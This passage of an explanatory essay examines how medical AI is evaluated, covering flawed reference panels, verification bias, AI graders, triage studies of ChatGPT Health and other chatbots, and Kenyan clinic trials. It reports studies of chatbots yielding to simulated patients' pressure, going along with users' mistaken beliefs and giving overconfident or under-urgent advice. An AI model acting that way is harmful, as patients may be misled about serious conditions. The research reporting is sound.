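| Cases truly right | 980 | 920 |
| Marks where the panel is right | 882 | 880 |
| Marks where the panel is wrong | 2 | 60 |
| Total score | 884 | 940 |

System B beats system A by 56 marks although it misdiagnoses four times as many patients. It also beats a perfect system, which would score 900. A system that reproduced all the panel's answers would score 1,000.

Both the doctors and the AI system in a comparison may share the panel's errors, which would raise their scores because the panel would mark those errors as correct. The doctors learned from much the same textbooks and guidelines as the panel. Language models learn from what doctors write, and developers may then train them further on doctors' ratings. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which side gains more.

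Bertens and colleagues warn of incorporation bias, which arises when the people setting the reference diagnosis can see the result of the test under study. A panel that reads the AI's answer first may lean towards it. The panel can guard against this by recording one diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and another afterwards, so that readers can see how much the diagnosis changed.

The reference diagnosis can also influence the AI. The patient conversations in the MIRA study came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after settling on a diagnosis. If they chose the wrong one, their summary may lead the AI to it too. McKinney and colleagues give a plainer example of this kind of leak, in which a record showing that antibiotics have been started gives a strong clue to a model meant to detect sepsis.

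### Truth that arrives late

Many diseases become obvious if doctors wait, but even in cancer, an answer that arrives long after the decision is hard to interpret. For *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast pathologists from Britain and Ireland reviewed ten screening biopsies on which local groups had failed to agree. They had to decide whether the cells looked abnormal in a way that can call for more tissue to be removed. In all ten cases, surgeons or radiologists had later removed more tissue and found no cancer, and the next yearly mammogram was normal.

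Anyone who called these biopsies worrying may still have been right. Once the tissue was removed, no one could learn what it would have become, and one normal mammogram doesn't rule out a slow cancer. A tumour found three years later would have been just as hard to interpret, since it might have been there at the time of the biopsy or started afterwards.

How long to wait is a matter of judgement. Only one of the three dementia specialists thought two years of follow-up was enough for a reference diagnosis. A panel that knows the original diagnosis also does not judge the later evidence afresh. The specialists said the diagnosis from the first visit had influenced their later one, and rated this influence at 5.7 out of 10 on average.

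### The missed cases that nobody counts

Doctors investigate people who seem ill and send the others home. This causes verification bias, because the people who get a definitive test are mostly those somebody already suspected of having the disease, and missed cases are not counted.

In a hypothetical example, an AI assesses 10,000 people with a suspicious mole, 500 of whom have skin cancer. It refers 1,000 people for a biopsy, including 400 with cancer, and reassures the other 9,000, including 100 with cancer. The AI has therefore found 80% of the cancers.

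Suppose that 5% of the people the AI reassured have a biopsy anyway, and that this finds 5 of the 100 cancers it missed. The hospital then has 405 cancers on record, of which the AI caught 400, so it appears to have found 98.8% of them. This percentage rises as fewer reassured people are tested.

Researchers can correct this if they choose whom to test. If the 450 reassured people who had biopsies were a random 5% sample, then the 5 cancers among them represent about 100, which brings the estimate back to 80%. Without such a sample, researchers can only guess at the correction. People who return because a mole has started to bleed are much more likely to have cancer than those who stay away, and some who stay away have moved or died. Bertens and colleagues warn that in studies that use follow-up, the patients who go on to have more tests are often not a random group.

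### Letting an AI do the marking

Marking thousands of written answers takes a lot of clinicians' time, so developers increasingly have language models do it, as OpenAI does for HealthBench. How well an AI grader agrees with clinicians depends on what it has to judge.

AI judges can agree with physicians almost perfectly about behaviour that is easy to see. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) examined whether AI systems gave in to pressure from simulated emergency patients. Two physicians rated 95 of the conversations and agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.94. The majority verdict of three AI judges agreed with each physician about as well (0.96 and 0.94). Agreement between the AI majority and the physicians was lower on the subtler question of whether a refusal had been appropriate, with a kappa of 0.87 for one physician and 0.77 for the other. The AI judges were also more lenient on this question,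 approving 56% of the conversations, while the physicians approved 49% and 44%.

Omissions are much harder to judge. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could identify medical answers that left out something a patient needed for safety. The models scored a randomly chosen complete answer above an incomplete one between 49% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

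Even when a model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one example, the clinician's reason was a missing warning against lifting weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model's was a missing mention of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The best of the three models was GPT-5 Mini, a small model from August 2025, so stronger graders may well do better.

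The same study gives a real example of how shared errors can inflate a score. HealthBench had no marks for the answers that DeLucia and colleagues wanted to use, so they had GPT-4.1 mark them against the physicians' criteria. Other models using the same criteria then scored 85% to 93% against GPT-4.1's marks. On a separate set of answers that clinicians had judged directly, marking against criteria did no better than guessing, although the models also had to write those criteria themselves. DeLucia and colleagues left the inflated figures out of their main analysis.

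The marking rule can matter as much as the marker. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* compared ten models' advice with a reference answer. About 56% of the responses agreed fully with the reference when the researchers marked only what the prompt had asked for, compared with 45.5% when they also penalised omissions. Most of the lost marks were for details that the prompt had not explicitly requested and that had to fit alongside other content in an explanation of at most 50 words.

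In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, a jury of AI graders agreed with the original expert panels more closely than the second human panel did. This is good evidence that AI graders can save experts' time, but weaker evidence that they mark correctly, because a grader that has learned to predict a panel's verdicts will also reproduce the panel's mistakes.

### Giving marks for reasonable disagreement

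Medical educators designed script concordance tests for situations in which experts differ, so the tests do not assume that each question has one right answer. The test-taker reads a patient's case and a possible diagnosis or decision, then learns a new fact and says how much it raises or lowers the likelihood that the diagnosis or decision is right. A panel of experts has already answered the same questions. The panel's most popular answer usually earns full marks, and any other answer earns marks in proportion to how many experts chose it.

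Suppose six of ten experts say a new blood result makes a diagnosis slightly more likely, three say it changes nothing and one says it makes the diagnosis much more likely. The most popular answer earns 1 mark, and the others earn 0.5 and about 0.17, in proportion to how many experts chose them. An expert picked at random from the panel would average 0.77. Real specialists scored about the same in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), averaging 77%, compared with 71% for trainees and 52% for medical students.

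To score 100%, a test-taker must choose the panel's most popular answer every time, which most panel members don't manage. If the lone dissenter in the example is right, an AI that agrees with that expert gets only a sixth of a mark. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain in *Script Concordance Tests* that test-takers who agree with the panel are inferred to be using information well. The inference is reasonable for a student, but it assumes that an AI can't use the information better than the panel does.

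McCoy and colleagues tested AI systems on 750 such questions in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, according to PcMED Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but fell short of senior trainees and fully qualified doctors. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that o1-preview, which reasons step by step, did worse than the simpler GPT-4o.

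The models' low scores seem to reflect their own mistakes, although the panels could in principle have been wrong instead. The reasoning models chose extreme answers too often, and treated new facts as important when those facts should have made no difference. These models are now well behind the best, so the results are better evidence of what the test can detect than of how well the AI systems of December 2026 perform.

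### Catching the panel's mistakes

Waiting for patients' outcomes can show that an AI was right and the panel wrong, provided that every patient is followed up and treatment does not obscure the answer. But this is slow. GPT-5.5 came out only eight months after GPT-5, so by the end of a two-year follow-up, most people would have stopped using the model being tested.

Blinded re-adjudication is faster. When the AI and the panel disagree, new experts review the case and both answers without knowing which came from the AI. This can show that the AI was right if the new experts recognise a correct answer the panel missed, as people often do once someone suggests it. The method doesn't help when the new experts make the same mistake as the panel.

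Reviewing only the disagreements also inflates the score of an AI that shares the panel's errors. Suppose that the new experts in the earlier example are always right. The review raises System A's score by 98 marks to 982 and System B's by 40 to 980. B misdiagnoses 80 patients and A only 20, but their scores are now almost equal because nobody re-examined the 60 cases that B and the panel both got wrong. The reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed.

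In a pairwise preference test, experts choose the better of two answers. This is useful for questions with no single correct answer, and the experts don't have to write a model answer themselves. But an expert who shares the panel's mistaken belief will prefer the answer that repeats it. Style also affects the choice. DeLucia and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers agreed with people's 85% of the time, but AI judges tended to favour longer answers and ones from their own model. A preference test shows which answer people find more convincing, so by itself it can't show that an AI is right where the experts are wrong.

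Agreement rates can sometimes show that an AI is better than the experts marking it, even if the true diagnoses are never known. Bertens and colleagues describe latent class analysis, a statistical method that treats the true diagnosis as unknown and estimates it from several imperfect tests. Suppose that an AI agrees with one panel on 88.4% of yes-or-no cases and with a second panel on 83.6%, while the panels agree with each other on only 78%. If all errors are independent and the AI and both panels do better than chance, the formula above fits just one set of accuracies, namely 98% for the AI, 90% for the first panel and 85% for the second. Under these assumptions, an AI that is better than both panels agrees with each of them more than they agree with each other. But an AI that has learned to imitate both panels can produce the same pattern, so the method depends on the errors being independent.

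The most convincing method is to register predictions before anyone knows the truth. The AI and the panel of doctors each record a probability for something that somebody will later check, such as whether a planned biopsy will show cancer. Researchers can score each prediction with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. If the AI gave 90%, the panel gave 30% and the biopsy shows cancer, the AI scores 0.01 and the panel 0.49. One case could be luck, but if system A and its panel registered predictions for the 1,000 cases above, they would disagree on 116, and accurate biopsies would show that A was right in 98 of them.

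The AI's predictions have to stay hidden from the treating doctors, or they may change who gets a biopsy. Hospitals can do this by running the AI on current patients while their care goes on as usual, which McKinney and colleagues call silent prospective deployment. The researchers should also fix the model version in advance and check every patient in the study the same way, including those the AI classifies as healthy.

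This works best for diseases with a definitive test. Many questions people ask a chatbot at home, such as whether a sore throat can wait until Monday, have no such test. Even trials of patient care sometimes rely on expert opinion for this reason. In one trial in Kenya, experts judged whether treatment had failed.

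## What happens when members of the public use these systems themselves?

In most of the tests so far, doctors, actors or a computer program supplied the facts of each case. Someone using a health assistant at home has to choose which facts to type, and then which parts of the reply to act on. An AI that diagnoses well from a complete description can fail this person at either step.

### The Oxford experiment

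In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested both steps with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. The team, mostly from Oxford, collected the data between August and October 2024 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that a person might face at home, with causes ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until all three agreed on the right course of action. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios also contained irrelevant information, so participants had to work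 out which details mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and could ask it as many questions as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. Each group gave 600 answers, with no more than two from any one person.

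The researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models, to see how well they did without a human user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
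| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group was more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition. Their odds of doing so (the chance of naming one divided by the chance of not naming one) were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that a doctor would want to rule out.

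The chatbots made no detectable difference to which action people chose. Across all four groups, 43% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

On their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". Their results support this for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to seek care, which matters more for safety. Communication was only part of the problem with that decision, because the models alone chose the right action 56% of the time on average. A participant who gave them every detail and followed their advice exactly would still often have chosen the wrong action.

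### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. The rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least 34 more from the conversation to the final answer.

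To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations the model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. One model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

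Participants had trouble recognising the right condition even when a chatbot suggested it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident", but a chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated their own confidence when judging psychiatric cases. They gave a high rating 96% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they underestimated an emergency. People without medical training may also miss differences in quality that doctors notice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave similar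 ratings to answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while five physicians saw clear differences. Ten people are too few to establish this, but the result is consistent with the Oxford experiment.

Bean and colleagues checked whether simpler tests would have revealed these problems. They gave the models 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions, and the models usually reached the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while people using that model scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

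The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right action 57% of the time, well above the human scores. They also varied less than real people would. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. The scenarios in which they did badly were not reliably the ones in which people did badly. A company that tests its assistant only with simulated patients could therefore overestimate how well it works and look for its weaknesses in the wrong scenarios.

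The participants were not ill themselves, which could have affected the results in either direction. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario can include and has a stronger reason to get the answer right, but may also be frightened or confused. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which an ordinary web search works well. A chatbot might have a larger advantage with rare conditions.

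### A test of ChatGPT Health

The Oxford team used general models from 2024. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had designed for health questions, within four days of its launch in January. No members of the public took part. The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, typed in prepared cases and recorded the advice.

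The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They then varied each of these 60 vignettes in 16 ways, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, which produced 960 replies. Each reply had to end with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

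Three physicians had set the correct levels. The table shows the results for the half of the vignettes where they accepted only one level.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Replies | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

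In 52% of its replies to emergency cases, ChatGPT Health advised less urgency than the case needed. In non-urgent cases, it advised the right level of urgency 35% of the time and too much the other 65%, mostly by one level. It never sent these patients to an emergency department. News accounts disagree about the non-urgent cases, and the paper's abstract gives the 35% in a sentence about failures, although those replies were correct.

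ChatGPT Health may over-triage non-urgent cases more than 65% of the time for home users. It over-triaged in 95% of its replies to non-urgent cases when the vignette contained only symptoms and history, which is all that most people at home can give. When the vignette also included normal test results, the figure fell to 34%.

The 52% error rate comes from 33 wrong replies out of 64, all of which concerned two conditions. Severe asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the errors (an error rate of 88%), and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for five (16%). In a separate test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health got all 128 replies right. These results show a serious weakness in one or two conditions where the danger lies in how the illness may develop, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health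 misses half of all emergencies.

The researchers also looked at when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to an American suicide and crisis line. The banner was not a dependable safety feature. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the vignette gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it added normal blood results. Ten of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts never produced the banner. It appeared more reliably for someone who had not thought of a method than for people who had, even though the latter are in more danger. Replies without the banner could still urge the person to get help, and all the replies to the 27-year-old advised seeing someone within 48 hours.

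OpenAI responded that few people yet had access to ChatGPT Health and that it was still improving safety before a wider release, according to *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*. That response was reasonable in February but no longer reasonable in July, when OpenAI opened the health features to adults across the United States. Mount Sinai plans more tests in areas such as children's care and medication safety, according to its announcement, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

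### Did the answer format cause the failures?

The Mount Sinai prompt required ChatGPT to answer with a letter and barred it from asking questions first, instructions that ordinary users do not give. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much these instructions had affected the results.

In a first experiment, the researchers wrote their own asthma case and gave it to each of five models 25 times as an open question and 25 times as multiple choice. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely, but only four times when it had to choose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro's emergency recommendations fell from 25 to none. Two Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats. Based on this and other cases, an early version of the paper argued that asking questions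 naturally restores the models' performance.

A second experiment undermined that argument. The researchers gave Mount Sinai's 60 vignettes to six models in four formats, including versions rewritten in a patient's own words.

| Wording and answer format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
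| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, free answers did worse on the emergencies, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim. The scoring explains much of the reversal. Mount Sinai's scale has no level between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The models often told patients to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if their glucose reading was high or they could not take one. The AI graders had to choose one of the two levels for this advice, and they chose the less urgent one. Every free answer that counted as under-triage was graded at that level.

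The answer key is also open to dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases that ChatGPT Health under-triaged. The physician who checked replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed about the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. This was one physician's opinion against three for the original standard, but most of the 52% depends on which is right.

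The criticism weakens the headline figure but does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not use the product, which was unavailable in Australia, so they tested other models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly to a model. Their experiment therefore did not test the product's suicide banner. The models also scored badly on the symptoms-only asthma case in every format.

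Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a conditional answer is a sensible first reply, because the patient can check and report back. They found such conditions in 60% of the free answers, and recommend testing longer conversations in which the patient's replies follow a script. This would be fairer to the models, but a scripted patient always takes the glucose reading and reports it correctly. The trouble in the Oxford experiment arose largely because people did not behave like that.

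### Wording and chance

Two people with the same illness may get different advice because they phrase their questions differently. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, on 6,614 pairs of questions such as "Does this treatment work?" and "Does this treatment not work?" The models received the same trial summaries for both questions in a pair, and their two answers pointed to the same conclusion 72.0% of the time.

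When the researchers asked the positive question twice in the same words, the answers agreed only 76.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore ordinary variation between runs, and the framing accounted for about four percentage points. The framing effect was larger in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view. Differently framed conversations agreed 70.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for repeated conversations. The models were no more sensitive to framing in plain language than in technical language, although the researchers tested this on only two types of question.

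Comments from other people can also change the advice. In borderline cases in the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation 13% of the time when it was given a statement such as a friend's opinion that the symptoms were nothing serious, compared with 3% without one. Just over half of the changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the advice stayed within the range that the physicians had accepted. Race and sex had no significant effect, but there were too few errors to rule one out. The data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

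In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 OpenAI models the same 45 cases ten times each to measure how much the advice varied between runs. The cases came from people who had asked an online community whether to seek care. With o4-mini at its high reasoning setting, 20 of the 45 cases got the right advice in some runs and the wrong advice in others, and a user who asks once cannot tell which they got.

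The models mostly erred on the side of caution, and accuracy rose by four points on average when the researchers took the least urgent of the ten answers. This rule would be dangerous in emergencies. GPT-5 with reasoning missed an emergency in three of 20 attempts. If a model has a 15% chance of missing an emergency on each independent attempt, the least urgent of ten answers will miss it 80% of the time.

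The choice of API or app can also affect a model's replies. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 through the API, ordinary ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health, three times each. The medical content differed only slightly more between routes than between repeated answers from the same route. But 91% of ChatGPT Health's replies asked the user for more information, compared with 76% for ordinary ChatGPT and 54% for the API. With GPT-5.4, replies through the API asked more often than ChatGPT's did. Most researchers use the API, so they may misjudge how well a product draws out missing facts, the step where many of the Oxford conversations went wrong.

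ChatGPT Health also failed to activate for eight of the 50 questions, even though the researchers had selected it. All eight were about someone else's health. A parent asking about a sick child may therefore be using a different product from the one evaluated in tests of ChatGPT Health.

### Have better models narrowed the gap?

Some newer models judge urgency well when they work alone. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 89% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to questions about breathing problems recommended an acceptable level of care. It under-triaged in four of 50 high-risk answers, compared with eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Kopka and colleagues found no steady improvement across OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2. The best, o1-mini from 2024, scored 74%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made 217 errors in 450 attempts,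 and all but one overstated the urgency. Newer models may therefore be safer in emergencies but no better at telling people when they can stay at home.

These tests of newer models all leave out the user, so they cannot show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has narrowed. An audit in *BMJ Open* cannot show this either, because it covers free chatbots as they were in February 2025. Google's *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) did involve patients, between November 2025 and May 2026, but they used AI to prepare for an appointment. The study compared specially designed assistants with a plain chatbot and did not test whether people judge urgency better with AI than without it.

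More medical knowledge alone would probably not help users much. In the Oxford experiment, the models could name a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in at most 34.5%. If those people had given a perfect model equally little information and made equally little use of its replies, their score would have risen only to about 36%. A model could help them far more by asking for missing information and making clear which of its suggestions matters most.

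The products of late 2026 may do some of this. ChatGPT Health asks more questions, and connected records can supply medical history that the user forgets to mention. People also return to a chatbot over time. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, followed 25 patients for four weeks and found that they used chatbots before and after seeing doctors, to prepare for appointments and to make sense of what they had heard. Repeated use gives people more chances to correct an omission, but a model that tends to agree with them may also go along with a mistaken belief more often.

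A company therefore cannot support a claim about its consumer assistant with results from the model alone. It also cannot assume that its highest-scoring model will serve users best. In the Oxford experiment, Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming relevant conditions on its own, but Command R+ mentioned one in more of its conversations, and its users then named the fewest. The differences between the models in conversation could be due to chance, but they give no sign that Llama 3's lead carried over to its users.

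Bean and colleagues did not include doctors, so their experiment cannot show that the participants would have fared better with one. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors and misunderstand the advice they get, although doctors are trained to draw out what patients omit. A fair test of whether an assistant outperforms doctors in home use would have people with the same symptoms consult either the assistant or a doctor, then score what they decided to do afterwards.

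## Can a clinical trial settle the question?

A trial that follows patients can show whether an AI improves their health, which tests based on answer keys or written scenarios cannot. The best evidence so far comes from two studies of one AI tool in the same chain of Kenyan clinics. In the 2025 study, clinicians who had the tool made fewer mistakes. The second, a randomised trial of nearly 10,000 patients published in 2026, could not establish that the patients did better.

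Besides random assignment, a good trial has two safeguards that a company's usage figures lack. The researchers name their main outcome in advance, which stops them from measuring twenty things and reporting only the one that favoured the AI. Ideally, the people who judge that outcome don't know which patients had the AI, so their expectations can't sway them.

A trial with these safeguards can still measure an outcome that doesn't matter. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries save clinicians time. Random assignment would show that the AI caused the saving, but not that the summaries kept everything the next doctor needed to know. McKinney and colleagues describe a related trade-off, in which the outcomes easiest to attribute to an AI often matter less to patients than an outcome such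 as death, which has many other causes.

### Checking clinicians' notes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and shows them a green, yellow or red signal. Red warns of a possibly serious problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge the warning but can overrule it. Patients never see the AI's advice. The Penda studies therefore compare clinicians who have an AI with clinicians who don't, and cannot show whether an AI alone would do better than either group.

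Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose clinician thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. The studies had to test whether such cases are common enough to change results across thousands of patients.

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits from this period. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

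In the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts left them unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. The tool reduced treatment errors by only about 4% that month, a result that chance could explain. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed each one how they compared with their peers, and the rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20%.

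The study has some weaknesses as evidence of better care. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the AI wrote longer notes, so a clinician who examined a patient just as carefully but wrote less could have been rated worse. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained a treatment error (a kappa of 0.22). OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

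Penda called patients eight days after their visits, and about 39% answered. Of these, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without AI said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and the outcomes of the other 61% are unknown.

### The randomised trial

The second study began four days after the first one ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without a nearly identical version of the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

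Follow-up was far better than in the first study. Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the AI telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and lost touch with only 90. Two Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know which clinicians had it, then reviewed each reported problem, and a third decided if they could not agree.

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It covered patients who came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm, including death. Missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions also counted, and these are failures of process, so even the main outcome was not purely a measure of patients' health.

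Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. This range of effects reasonably compatible with the data includes 1, meaning no difference, so the trial did not show that the tool helped.

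The records did improve. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Chance is unlikely to explain either result.

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

Slightly more patients had treatment failures with AI, but the adjusted result leans in the AI's favour. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

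| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where more people do badly anyway. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

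Patient numbers were similarly uneven in the Kenyan trial. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw a clinician with AI, while at Pipeline only 90 of 675 did. Random assignment balances groups well when many units are assigned, but this trial assigned 103 clinicians, not its 9,691 patients. A few busy clinicians with many difficult patients could also have raised the raw rate, and the statistical model allows for that too. Differences of this kind are the most likely reason for the reversal.

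The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is still uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Michigan Public told its audience that there was "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the adjusted fall in the odds, while the number of failures rose from 94 to 102.

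The researchers estimate that the AI prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. A large increase in failures and a very large benefit are therefore both unlikely, although the trial does not quite rule out the halving of failures it was designed to detect. A separate analysis by the same team put the lower limit of the odds ratio at 0.50.

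Preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would be worthwhile. The AI model cost about four cents per patient, so each prevented failure would have cost $8 in model fees. The trial's results are consistent with a benefit of this size, but also with no benefit.

The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. Clinicians with and without it worked in the same buildings and could swap advice, and an error briefly gave some of the control group access. Some control clinicians may also have used AI Consult during the first study, which had ended only days before. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians using the tool learned to avoid mistakes before it flagged them, and any control clinicians who had learned this would have kept doing it without the tool.

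### How many patients would be enough?

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving failures is a lot to expect from a tool that comments on notes. A fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, or one failure in five prevented, would be a more modest hope. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

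Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the AI. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The squared bracket is about 7.85. With rates of 0.020 and 0.016, the middle term is 0.0196 + 0.0157, or 0.0353, and the squared difference is 0.000016. The formula gives about 17,300 patients per group, but the trial had fewer than 4,700 in each.

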